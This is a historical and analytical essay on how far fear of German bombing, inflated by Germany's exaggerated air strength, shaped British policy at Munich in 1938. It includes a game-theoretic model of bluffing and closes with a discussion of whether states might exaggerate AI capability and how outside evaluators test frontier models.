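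The Dominions' views help show how much the air threat mattered, because no German bomber could reach Canada, Australia or South Africa. Yet on 24 September all the high commissioners, the Dominions' diplomatic representatives in London, personally favoured accepting the Godesberg terms. The *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives on 27 September 1938* records that they told MacDonald war over the remaining issues would not be justified. They said their governments would probably join in, but reluctantly. Vincent Massey of Canada and Charles te Water of South Africa feared that war would strengthen opponents of the British connection at home. MacDonald replied that the principle of negotiation rather than force was at stake.

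The comparison is imperfect because these men lived in London and had seen its trenches and gas masks. But the arguments in the note are about whether the cause was good enough and whether the Commonwealth would hold together. People whose countries had nothing to fear from the Luftwaffe could therefore reach Chamberlain's conclusion for other reasons.

### Japan and Italy, public opinion and the army

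Ministers also had to consider Japan and Italy. In December 1937 the Chiefs of Staff had advised that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be strong enough to fight Germany, Italy and Japan together. The danger was real in the long run but probably smaller in September 1938 than the Chiefs thought. Japan was bogged down in China, and Ferguson judges that the British and French navies could easily have inflicted heavy losses on the Italian fleet.

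Public opinion was less of an obstacle to resisting Germany than later defenders of Munich have sometimes supposed, and by late September it was not forcing ministers to give way. Ferguson cites a poll taken soon after Germany annexed Austria, in which 43 per cent opposed promising help to Czechoslovakia, a third supported it and the rest had no opinion. At about the time of the Godesberg talks, a survey by Mass Observation, a social research organisation, found 22 per cent in favour of appeasement and 40 per cent against. Polling was new and crude, and the two surveys asked different questions, so opinion may have shifted less than the figures suggest. But Henderson was worried enough about the growing opposition to Chamberlain to raise it with the Americans.

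Britain's small army was the firmest constraint, because nobody could enlarge it in a few weeks. War was still possible, since Britain could offer France its navy and air force, as it did on 26 September. But France would have had to do nearly all the fighting on land, and Chamberlain did not trust the French high command to attack.

### Why Britain fought a year later

Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, when the Luftwaffe was larger than it had been at the time of Munich. At first sight, this is strong evidence that fear of bombing did not keep Britain out of war in 1938, since a larger bomber force should have deterred it in 1939 as well.

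The usual reply is that Britain's defences had improved, which is true. Grimwood notes that radar covered most of Britain by then and that British aircraft production had caught up with Germany's. More than half of Fighter Command's squadrons now had Hurricanes or Spitfires.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German first-line aircraft, without transports | 2,999 | 3,609 |
| Latest forecast of sustained bombing of Britain | 644 tons a day | 700 tons a day |
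| British radar cover | Roughly Norfolk to Kent | Most of Britain |
| Aircraft production | Britain well behind Germany | About equal |
| Conscription in Britain | None | Introduced that spring |
| Territory in dispute | Mainly German districts | Poland, after the occupation of Prague |

Official forecasts of casualties in London were higher in 1939 than in 1938, despite better defences, because planners expected more tons of bombs and more casualties per ton. Ministers may still have felt safer because they could see fighters and radar stations, though the forecasts gave them little reason to feel that way.

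The dates suggest another explanation for the change of policy. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939, and Chamberlain announced a guarantee to Poland on 31 March. Britain's air defences cannot have improved much in those sixteen days, but the occupation had provided new evidence about Hitler. He had taken territory where few Germans lived, so Chamberlain could no longer argue that Hitler only wanted to bring Germans into the Reich.

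In a letter of March 1938, Chamberlain argued from geography against guaranteeing Czechoslovakia. Within a year he guaranteed Poland, which was no easier to defend. Churchill later pointed this out, in a passage that Murray sets beside the letter. The inconsistency weakens Chamberlain's strategic argument as an explanation of Britain's decision and strengthens the view that his beliefs about Hitler mattered most.

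However, the guarantee to Poland was meant to deter Germany, and threatening war is easier than starting one. The improvement in air defence may have mattered more in September 1939, when Hitler had ignored the threat and ministers had to carry it out. But so much else had changed since September 1938 that comparing the two months cannot isolate the effect of the fighters.

### A decision with several sufficient causes

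Fear of air attack could have influenced Chamberlain's decision even if he would have made the same one without it. If he believed both that Hitler's claim was limited and that London was undefended, and either belief was enough to make him accept the transfer of the Sudetenland, then removing one would not have changed the result. Testing each belief separately in this way would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

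It is harder to tell how much fear of air attack counted in a Cabinet's decision than in one person's, because ministers can agree for different reasons. On 19 September Duff Cooper wanted to put off an appalling war, Halifax wanted quick agreement with France, and Chamberlain wanted a European settlement. Removing the threat of German bombers might have changed one or two votes but not the result.

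Air fear was probably not necessary for Britain to agree to the transfer of the Sudetenland. In March, Chamberlain had given up the idea of defending Czechoslovakia for a reason that did not depend on bombers, and the Dominion representatives favoured concession although their own countries were safe from bombing. It is impossible to say whether air fear alone would have been enough, because other factors were always present.

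The Godesberg terms are a better test of how much the fear of air attack counted, because the Cabinet divided over them. The fear was not enough to make ministers accept the terms, even after Chamberlain described his flight over London. But the danger of air attack was one of his two main arguments for accepting, and the fear must have made the invitation to Munich more welcome.

The answer also depends on when one imagines the fear disappearing. If ministers had learned in mid-September 1938 that the Luftwaffe could not devastate London, they would still have had two poorly equipped divisions, Dominions whose support was doubtful, and a prime minister who believed Hitler's aims were limited. If they had known in 1934 that no knock-out blow was coming, they might have spent more on the army and had more to offer France by 1938, although the Treasury would still have objected to the cost.

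Any fear of air attack that Germany's exaggeration added probably mattered most in the last week of September, when the Cabinet was most divided. If Duff Cooper and his allies had had an accurate account of the Luftwaffe on 24 September, they could have answered Chamberlain's story of the bomber over the Thames. Chamberlain would then have had to defend the Godesberg terms mainly by citing his trust in Hitler.

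## What the exaggeration later cost Germany

The exaggeration had been helping Hitler's opponents since 1935, whatever it gained him in the last week of September 1938. Britain rearmed sooner because of it, and Göring bought aircraft for show at the expense of spare parts. After Munich, German commanders also came to believe that the threat of their bombers could keep Britain and France out of a war.

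### Britain's reply to the parity claim

Two months after Hitler claimed air parity, Lord Londonderry, the air minister, gave the House of Lords the figures for a new British air programme. According to TIME's *Great Britain* (1935), the home air force then had 580 first-line aircraft. The previous programme would have raised that to 840 by March 1937, and the new one would raise it to about 1,500, some 660 more than previously planned. Hitler's claim was not the only reason for the increase, but the Cabinet believed it and so insisted on finishing two years sooner than the Air Staff had proposed.

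The extra aircraft Britain ordered probably did Germany little harm. According to the official RAF history on ibiblio, the first expansion schemes had to use existing types because the modern ones were still under development. In September 1939 the RAF's home force had 1,476 first-line aircraft, fewer than Britain had planned to have by March 1937.

Britain's growing capacity to build aircraft mattered more. A scheme of February 1936 set aside £50 million for reserves and brought motor manufacturers into aircraft production through new "shadow factories". Ministers adopted it partly because of Japanese pressure in the Far East and a quarrel with Italy over Abyssinia. Output rose only slowly until German troops entered Austria in March 1938, when the Cabinet stopped shielding ordinary trade from the demands of rearmament. British factories delivered 158 aircraft that April and 781 in September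 1939. The annexation of Austria probably did more to cause that increase than Germany's exaggeration of its air strength.

Grimwood gives the annual figures:

| Aircraft built | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, all types | 2,827 | 7,940 | 15,049 |
| Britain, fighters | 371 | 1,324 | 4,283 |
| Germany, all types | 5,235 | 8,295 | 10,247 |

British aircraft output had nearly reached the German level by the spring of 1939. From March to May British factories delivered an average of 683 aircraft a month, while Germany averaged 691 a month over the whole year. But more than half of Britain's 1939 output was trainers and miscellaneous types. Excluding those, Britain built 3,731 aircraft, compared with 4,733 German combat aircraft, so Germany still led in warplanes that year. In 1940 Britain's total output was nearly 50 percent higher than Germany's.

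### The turn to fighters

Until the last year of peace, the RAF formed at least two new bomber squadrons for every new fighter squadron. The Air Staff thought the best protection against bombers was to attack the enemy's air force in its own country. The Munich crisis weakened that policy. *The Eve of the War* relates that Sir Kingsley Wood announced in the autumn of 1938 that fighters would have priority. On 7 November the Cabinet approved 3,700 extra fighters in principle and authorised orders for half of them. According to Grimwood, the Cabinet rejected Wood's plan to concentrate bomber production on heavy bombers solely because of cost.

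The table shows how many squadrons had Britain's two best fighters. The 1940 figures come from *Equipment and Location of British Fighter Squadrons*, an appendix to Collier's official history.

| Fighter squadrons | September 1938 | September 1939 | 9 July 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 5 | 16 | 30 |
| Spitfire | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| All types | 29 | 39 | 57 |

Three of the Hurricane squadrons in the last column were still forming or re-equipping. Collier's own total for July 1940 is 58, but he lists No. 238 Squadron twice. *The Battle of Britain*, a chapter of the same history, adds that after heavy losses in France, the fighter force was by then shorter of trained pilots than of aircraft.

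Germany's reputation for bombing thus encouraged Britain to build the kind of force best able to defeat bombers. But the British had largely created the fear of a knock-out blow themselves, and other considerations also influenced ministers. *The Crucible of War*, a military history published by the Government of Canada, quotes a historian who found that Cabinet decisions on air programmes between 1936 and 1939 rested on financial and political arguments and "hardly ever on strictly military ones". Ministers who wanted more fighters could have cited the Hurricane, the Spitfire and radar, but generally did not.

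British fear also helped Germany, because money Britain spent on air defence was not available for its army. According to Grimwood, one reason Germany won in France in 1940 was that Britain had failed to send even one full armoured division there.

British work on radar began before Hitler made his parity claim to Simon, so the claim cannot have prompted it. An Air Ministry committee under the scientist Henry Tizard began looking for new methods of air defence on 28 January 1935, because listening devices no longer gave enough warning of faster aircraft. On 26 February, a month before Hitler's claim, Robert Watson Watt and his colleagues watched a receiver detect a bomber as it flew through radio waves from the transmitter at Daventry.

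Alarm about Germany may have made it easier for Britain to fund radar. The government approved a main chain of twenty radar stations in August 1937, and all twenty were working when war began, though with imperfect equipment. But David Jordan argues in *Air Power Review* that Britain developed its air defences carefully throughout the interwar period. That period includes the 1920s, when Britain had no German air force to fear.

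### Too little behind the front line

Göring refused to set aside 20 to 30 per cent of production for spare parts, although under the Luftwaffe's own doctrine a unit was ready for combat only if it had good maintenance and supplies.

With fewer aircraft and more spares, Germany might have had a slightly stronger air force, though the smaller total would have made a less impressive newspaper headline. At the Luftwaffe's August 1938 serviceability rate of 57 per cent, a force of 1,000 aircraft could put 570 into the air. At 80 per cent, roughly the rate a year later, a force of 750 could put up 600. This comparison overstates the likely gain, because new aircraft types and frequent accidents also kept serviceability down in 1938, and more spares would not have solved those problems.

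Britain had begun with a similar weakness, but in the year after Munich it assembled about 300 reserve fighters and set up six repair depots, so badly damaged aircraft no longer had to go back to the manufacturer. Germany did much less to correct the problem. According to Murray's history on ibiblio, the Luftwaffe kept favouring first-line strength throughout the war and was chronically short of spares.

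A country that expects to win a war in weeks can reasonably put most of its aircraft at the front, as Germany did, and the Luftwaffe was strong enough for the campaigns in Poland and France. Not everyone in the Air Ministry shared the obsession with numbers. In 1935, Milch refused to increase production of models he considered out of date.

The wish to frighten foreigners probably does not explain the whole problem, either. Göring had also wanted large numbers to impress Hitler, and that motive remained after 1939, when Germany had little reason to give foreign visitors guided tours. Shortages of metal and poor factory management would have made it hard to build up reserves in any case.

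### An air force five times as large

On 14 October 1938, two weeks after the Munich agreement, Göring told a conference that Hitler had ordered him to make the Luftwaffe five times as large. The target date was 1942. If Hitler meant five times its strength that September, he wanted about 15,000 first-line aircraft.

According to Murray, the air force Hitler demanded would have needed 85 per cent of the world's aviation fuel. Germany imported much of its fuel and was running out of foreign currency to pay for it. In January 1939 Hitler announced cuts to the armed forces' raw material allocations, including a 47 per cent cut in aluminium. That year German factories built two-thirds of the 7,095 combat aircraft set out in one of the official production plans, which fell well short of Hitler's demand.

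Senior officers realised the programme was impossible. Hans Jeschonnek, whom Göring made chief of the Luftwaffe's general staff in February 1939, replied, "Gentlemen, in my view it is our duty to support the Führer". His staff went on drawing up mobilisation plans that differed from what Udet's technical departments expected the factories to build.

Hitler's order to make the Luftwaffe five times larger shows how little he understood about what it needed, and Göring's habit of giving him impressive totals must have contributed to that. The order is weaker evidence that Hitler overrated the air force he already had, because he would have had less reason to demand such an expansion if he had thought it could already crush Britain.

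### What Felmy concluded from the panic in London

In May 1939 General Felmy, who still commanded the Second Air Fleet, reviewed the spring's planning for an air war against Britain and told his subordinates that the Luftwaffe had none of the prerequisites for a successful bombing campaign there. He said it would not have a single air division fully trained and ready for the task that summer, and he doubted it could achieve more than limited success in 1940. He called his fleet's equipment and preparations totally inadequate.

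Felmy nevertheless thought the panic in London during the Munich crisis indicated that a massive attack on the city might break Britain's resistance. *The Easy War*, the next chapter of Murray's history, adds that Felmy believed war hysteria was already widespread in Britain and wanted Germany to exploit it more boldly than its government had in the First World War.

Felmy's reasoning was partly circular. British officials had overestimated German bombing, so they handed out gas masks and had trenches dug in the parks. Felmy then took the public's alarm as evidence that German bombing would be effective. But some of what he called panic was people following their government's instructions, and people who are frightened before an air raid will not necessarily demand surrender after one.

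German officers had more direct evidence from Spain, but it was mixed. One Luftwaffe report said that repeated attacks on a poorly defended city had "deeply impressed and depressed" its people. But Captain Heye, a naval officer, reported after a visit in 1938 that raids on targets of little military value, which often hit women and children, seemed to strengthen resistance, and that the Basques still resented the bombing of Guernica.

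Felmy was speculating to his own commanders rather than issuing a plan, and he still did not think his force was ready. But many other Luftwaffe officers also expected bombing to break civilian morale. Murray thinks this expectation helps explain why the Luftwaffe turned from fighting the RAF to bombing London during the Battle of Britain. The bombing went on for months, but Britain did not ask for peace.

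### The gamble over Poland

In the same month as Felmy's review, the Luftwaffe's intelligence section reported that fear of air attack in London and Paris had contributed directly to the surrender at Munich. It thought a war in eastern Europe might quite possibly stay local, whatever Britain and France had promised. *The Easy War* describes a consensus in the Luftwaffe that the threat of bombing would keep the Western powers out.

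The intelligence officers had some reason to believe that threatening to bomb worked. In March 1939 Hitler had told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that bombers would leave half of Prague in ruins within two hours unless he signed away his country's independence, and Hácha had signed. But Prague was within easy reach of German bombers and had no ally ready to fight for it. Chamberlain had also given way at Munich partly because he believed Hitler's aims were limited, and he stopped believing this when Germany occupied Prague. The officers gave bombers too much of the credit for Munich, and so overlooked a reason why the same threat might fail over Poland.

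In early July 1939, the Luftwaffe's technical experts put on a misleading display for Hitler and Göring at the Rechlin test centre, implying that aircraft still in design or testing were close to production. The experts wanted a larger share of the defence budget, but the display also strengthened Hitler's belief that Germany would keep its lead in the air. Göring recalled in 1942 that "the Führer took the most serious decisions on the basis of that display". He may have exaggerated the display's importance, because by then he had good reason to blame his engineers for decisions he had shared in.

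The dates are evidence against Göring's version. According to the Nuremberg text of *The Fuehrer's speech, to the Commanders in Chief on 22 August 1939*, Hitler said he had decided in the spring on a conflict with Poland. That was before the display and perhaps before the intelligence report. Both could have made him more confident about carrying out his decision, but they probably did not cause it.

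In the same speech Hitler put first his own historical uniqueness and the chance that an assassin could kill him at any time. He then said that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years. He also despised the men he had met at Munich, and Britain's slow talks with Moscow and its offer of a loan to Germany gave him little reason to change his mind. The pact he signed with the Soviet Union in August removed the most dangerous ally Poland could have had.

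In a letter to Mussolini on 26 August, Hitler listed air superiority among his reasons for accepting the risk of war with the West. Germany did have the larger air force, but he was wrong to expect this to frighten Britain and France into staying out. He had also told his commanders, according to the text on Speakola, that Britain was still vulnerable from the air but that this could change in two or three years. British rearmament, which his own claims had helped to speed up, had become an argument for acting soon. He still underestimated it, crediting Britain with only 150 anti-aircraft guns less than two weeks before it deployed 695 heavy ones.

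Hitler had limited faith in bombing. *The Easy War* lists the Luftwaffe's unreadiness as one of his reasons for negotiating in September 1938. In November 1939 his air intelligence chief, Joseph Schmid, proposed not attacking the French and using the whole Luftwaffe against British imports. The high command ruled that such an attack had to wait until the army had beaten the Allied armies or seized the coast opposite Britain.

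Belief in the bluff therefore probably made attacking Poland look safer to Hitler, but he had strong reasons to attack without it. His letter to Mussolini shows that he was prepared for the West to fight. He was less prepared for the economic consequences. He had assured his generals that Germany need not fear a blockade, but in January 1940 its imports were worth 186 million reichsmarks, down from 472 million a year earlier.

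## Why an exaggerated threat can be believed

A government may give way to a threat it thinks is probably false. If the feared outcome is terrible enough, even a small chance that the threat is real can outweigh the harm of conceding. A simple model shows how small that chance can be. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure anything about Britain or Germany in 1938.

### How much belief a bluff needs

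One country, the threatener, makes a demand of another, the defender. Conceding costs the defender c. Resisting costs it w if the threatener is weak and L if the threatener is strong. The defender cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces, and it puts the probability of a strong one at p. Its expected cost of resisting is

pL + (1 − p)w

Conceding is the cheaper choice when this is greater than c, which happens when

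p > (c − w)/(L − w)

With c = 10, w = 2 and L = 100, the threshold is 8/98, or about 8 per cent, so the defender should concede even if it is 90 per cent sure that the threatener is weak. If L is only 30, the threshold rises to 8/28, or about 29 per cent, so a bluff has to be more convincing when the feared outcome is less severe.

The target of a threat can inflate L itself, as British planners did by assuming fifty casualties per ton of bombs. The American political scientist Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that the British overestimated the damage from each ton by a factor of 25. Titmuss's casualty figures for large cities suggest an error of about threefold, but even that matters because the two thresholds above differ by about the same factor.

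A bluff is unnecessary when the defender would rather concede than fight even a weak opponent, because it will then concede whatever it believes about the enemy's bombers. Chamberlain may have been near this position in March 1938, since a long war to restore Czechoslovakia would have brought heavy losses even without a raid on London.

New evidence changes p. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the threatener is strong, then sees an impressive air display that 80 per cent of strong states and 40 per cent of weak ones would stage. Of 1,000 such threateners, 50 would be strong and 950 weak. Forty of the strong ones and 380 of the weak ones would hold the display, so a state that holds it has a 40 in 420 chance of being strong, or about 9.5 per cent. The display therefore raises p above the 8 per cent threshold but leaves it far below the 29 per cent one.

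The table shows how persuasive a display must be to move a defender from a 5 per cent belief to the point of conceding, with w held at 2.

| Cost of conceding (c) | Feared outcome (L) | Threshold | How many times likelier the display must be from a strong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 29% | 7.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 18% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 64% | 34 |

A bigger demand therefore needs a more convincing threat. Hitler demanded more at Godesberg, and the Cabinet that had accepted the transfer of the Sudetenland rejected his new terms within a week. The model fits the rejection but cannot fully explain it, because Halifax's change of mind did not depend on any new estimate of German bombers.

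### Displays that a weak state can also stage

If weak states are as likely to stage the display as strong ones, the defender learns nothing from it. In the example, 40 strong states and 760 weak ones would stage it, and the probability of strength would stay at 5 per cent. If only one weak state in a hundred could manage it, the same display would raise the probability to about 81 per cent. A larger or louder display is more convincing only if it is harder for a weak state to copy.

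Weak states have good reason to imitate strong ones. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagined two states dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each, with an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Now suppose one state persuades the other that it would win four times out of five, although the real balance of power hasn't changed. The other state's expected gain from war falls from $30 to nothing, so it should accept almost any offer.

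A state that exaggerates its strength makes the same claim a strong state would make, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind. Fearon proved a version of this for a state that announces its position before an opponent decides how much to demand. If making the announcement does not itself leave the state worse off, the opponent makes the same demand whatever it hears, unless it chooses its demand at random. In his model the defender makes the announcement, but the reasoning also applies to a state making a threat. By this logic, Hitler's statement to Simon in March 1935 that Germany had reached air parity was very weak evidence.

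A state that discounts all such claims can also be wrong, because some are true. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon points out that Japan could not have corrected the Russians simply by announcing that its forces were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it.

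A strong state can get round this problem with a costly signal, an act that a weak state could not carry out or fake. In Fearon's words, the signal must be one that a less capable or less resolute state "might not wish to send". Jervis had drawn a similar distinction in 1970. According to Snyder's profile, *Robert Jervis*, Jervis separated signals of intention that are easy to send from "indices", which are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is.

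*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilisation. Britain did both in the last week of September 1938, when the Foreign Office publicly promised to stand by France and the navy mobilised. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds two more mechanisms and reports experiments on all four. Each made a threat more credible when its costs were high, and one did so even when its costs were low.

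Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without much expense. Letting Lindbergh fly a Bf 109 fits this argument, because it required almost nothing of Germany and a country without a good fighter could not have done it. But the flight was credible evidence only of the aircraft's quality, and Lindbergh's most misleading statements were about numbers of aircraft.

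Germany's nearly 3,000 first-line aircraft were expensive, and Fearon lists building weapons among the costly signals. But Göring saved money on spare parts, which foreigners did not count, so a squadron that could fight for a week looked much like one that could fight for a month. The aircraft were good evidence that Germany had spent heavily on air power, but weaker evidence that it could keep up a bombing campaign.

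Real governments weigh evidence less neatly than the defender in the model. The Cabinet believed Hitler's parity claim, while the Air Staff, which had better information, doubted it. Yarhi-Milo argues in *International Security* that personal biases and organisations' interests and habits affect which signs observers find credible, so political leaders and intelligence services can judge the same adversary differently.

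Repetition can also mislead people. In the model, three independent displays, each twice as likely if a state is strong as if it is weak, raise the belief that it is strong from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, enough to cross even the higher threshold. Three reports of one display should raise it only to 9.5 per cent. Jervis notes that people often treat events as independent confirmation of their beliefs when the events look like confirmation only because of those beliefs. In September 1938 Lindbergh's opinion reached ministers through Kennedy, Bonnet and Lady Astor's friends, and anyone who heard it twice could easily have mistaken it for two separate opinions.

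### Conditions that helped the bluff in 1938

Six conditions made it easier for foreigners to believe in an exaggerated Luftwaffe and to act on that belief.

1. Germany had a core of real strength. Its air force was the largest in western Europe, and some of its aircraft were excellent. A later German deception lacked such a core. In 1941 Germany pretended to be preparing an invasion of England, to hide its plans to attack the Soviet Union. The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, counts this among the failures. The supposed invasion force included eight infantry divisions, but Germany had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry it.

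2. No outsider could inspect the force independently, and guided tours did not reveal its shortages. According to the US Army manual, deception becomes harder as the target gains more sources of information, but within limits it becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of them.

3. The fear already existed. Harold Macmillan, a Conservative MP in 1938 and later prime minister, recalled that people then thought of air warfare "rather as people think of nuclear warfare today". Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, quotes him. In 110 of the 131 historical deceptions that the US Army manual counts, the deceivers built on something the target already believed, and surprise was likelier when they did. The collection covers military surprises of many kinds, so its percentages may not apply to peacetime bluffs.

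4. No recent war between great powers had tested the weapon. The wars in Spain, Ethiopia and China gave ambiguous evidence, and Overy writes that British military chiefs dismissed them as minor conflicts between unequal opponents. To imagine an attack on London, politicians had little to go on except gloomy military forecasts and fiction. In *War over England* (1936), a retired air commodore, L. E. O. Charlton, described a German air campaign that defeated Britain in two days and began with just 18 aircraft.

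5. Several groups in Britain had reasons to accept high estimates. Jervis argues that the RAF owed its independence to the idea that bombing could win wars. Supporters of appeasement could use the estimates to show that war would cost too much, and its opponents could use them to demand rearmament. He goes so far as to say that the estimates were as much a product of these policies as a cause of them. His argument works better for 1938 than for 1934 and 1935, when the Air Ministry's forecasts were low.

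6. The demand seemed cheaper than war. Hitler was asking for the mainly German districts of another country. Fear may also have made the concession look cheaper than it was. Jervis observes that leaders who find the danger of war intolerable tend to play down the cost of retreating. If that lowers c from 10 to 5 in the model, the threshold falls to 3 per cent. The defender's starting belief of 5 per cent is already above that, so it concedes without seeing any display.

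A single case cannot show that a bluff needs all six factors, or how much each contributed. Jervis gives most weight to what the British already believed. He calls their fear an example of "self-deterrence", in which people are deterred partly by their own imagination. He argues that German exaggeration was far too small to explain that fear.

Germany deterred itself in a similar way over poison gas. By 1939 it had a substantial lead in chemical weapons, including new nerve gases, but its intelligence service did not know this. According to Overy, German officials assumed that the Western powers had stockpiled more gas than Germany and could drop it on German cities. This helped deter Germany from using gas, although Britain and France had not displayed their chemical weapons. They did have gas, so the danger of retaliation was real.

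### Sorting what a country reveals and conceals

An intelligence officer trying to detect a bluff usually has many reports of uneven quality. In a 2007 book on detecting deception, Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz proposed sorting such reports by whether the other side is revealing or concealing something, and whether that thing is fact or fiction. The table below gives examples from the German case.

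| | Fact | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Letting Lindbergh fly a real Bf 109 | Claiming air parity in March 1935 |
| Conceal | Shortages of trained crews and spare engines | Withholding the details that would have exposed the parity claim |

The last and least obvious cell covers what a deceiver does to protect a lie. Analysts can widen it to include the offices that run a long deception, such as Germany's bureau for covert rearmament, or a committee in Iraq under Saddam Hussein that officially worked with United Nations weapons inspectors but actually obstructed them. Such offices employ people and spend money, so they may leave traces even when the weapons are well hidden. An empty cell may mean that there is no deception, or that the analyst has not looked in the right places.

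The grid can help show gaps in knowledge. A British officer who had filled the "reveal" row with flypasts and factory tours might have noticed how little he knew about maintenance and training, and asked for reports on them. But to place each report correctly, he would have needed to know already whether it was true, which was what he was trying to find out.

Some evidence also fits more than one cell. The Do 17 at Zurich, for example, was a real aircraft that gave a false impression. The US Army manual points out that a deceiver can mislead an opponent by telling only the truth. And the grid has no place for errors that the deceiver did not cause. An officer in 1938 could have sorted every German claim correctly and still wrongly believed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people.

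### What the model leaves out

In the model, no further demands follow a concession. If the defender instead expects three more demands of the same size, it loses 40 rather than 10 by conceding, and the threshold rises from 8 to 39 per cent. This may help to explain why Britain guaranteed Poland after Germany occupied Prague, despite the threat of bombing.

It also has only one defender, whereas in 1938 Britain and France each had to guess what the other would do, and a threat that frightened one could weaken both. Other countries were watching too. Roosevelt believed that the Luftwaffe had deterred Britain and France at Munich, and according to Overy he then pressed for a large American air force.

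The model also leaves out reputation. If a country is caught exaggerating, others might not believe its next threat. Jervis compares this to poker, where opponents may call a player who has just been caught bluffing, or may reason that the player would not dare to bluff again so soon. He thinks scholars do not know enough to say when each will happen.

Bluffers can also misjudge why an opponent did what they wanted. In 1944 the Allies staged a false threat to Norway, and they concluded that it had worked when German troops stayed there. According to the US Army manual, Hitler kept the troops in Norway because he thought it vital, not because the deception had fooled him. Luftwaffe intelligence made a similar mistake in 1939 when it overestimated how much the fear of bombing had contributed to the Munich agreement.

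In the model the defender can only concede or resist, but a frightened country can also attack first. Some Air Ministry officials wanted to plan a first strike on Germany, even though it would bring retaliation. Ministers refused because they did not want to lose the moral advantage of being attacked first. An exaggerated threat is therefore dangerous to the country that makes it, especially if the opponent thinks that waiting will make things worse.

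The defender can also rearm, as Britain did, which may reduce L before the next crisis. If better defences cut L from 100 to 30, a 9.5 per cent belief would no longer be enough to produce a concession.

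## Exaggerating AI capability: which conditions hold today

There seems to be no documented case of a state winning a concession by overstating its artificial intelligence. Recent research mostly deals with related questions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to study how a state with a decisive lead in AI might convince a rival that it would not abuse that lead. *Synthetic Deterrence* (2026), a conference paper, considers states that use AI to fabricate evidence of military strength, replacing real demonstrations with computer-generated simulations. Such simulations would be a modern version of the Luftwaffe's repainted transports, and a state could use them to exaggerate any weapon.

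Judging whether a bluff about AI itself could work therefore requires looking at the conditions that helped Germany in 1938. Several of them hold today, but a frightened rival would have options besides giving way.

### Real strength and existing fear

The United States and China, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) places at the forefront of AI development, both have real strength to exaggerate. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI and reports, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both American companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model, a research version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. A country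 a few months behind could plausibly claim to be ahead, while one with nothing comparable could hardly do so.

The fear also exists already, and it centres on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) similarly warns that a large lead in AI might weaken the fear of retaliation that has discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other since the late 1950s.

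Superintelligence does not exist yet. The internal models Mills describes fall short of it, though recent advances have shocked the researchers who work on them. A government that claimed to be close to superintelligence would be making an announcement that many of its rivals already expect from someone.

### What a rival can test

A foreign government can test a released AI model far more thoroughly than an air attaché could test a German bomber. It can open an account, set the model thousands of tasks and compare the results with those of its own models. It may still be unable to test some abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*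 (2026).

Unreleased models are much harder to judge. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. A rival would have had to rely on Anthropic's account. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the next month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

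Both companies have since let outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Sizov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

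On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had a broader right over this assessment, which let it redact anything non-public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

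Even the people who saw that evidence were unsure what it meant. METR's central estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At the bottom of that range, a year's work achieves what used to take about sixteen months, and at the top, what used to take three years. A foreign government with only the redacted version could not easily refute a claim anywhere in that range.

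OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

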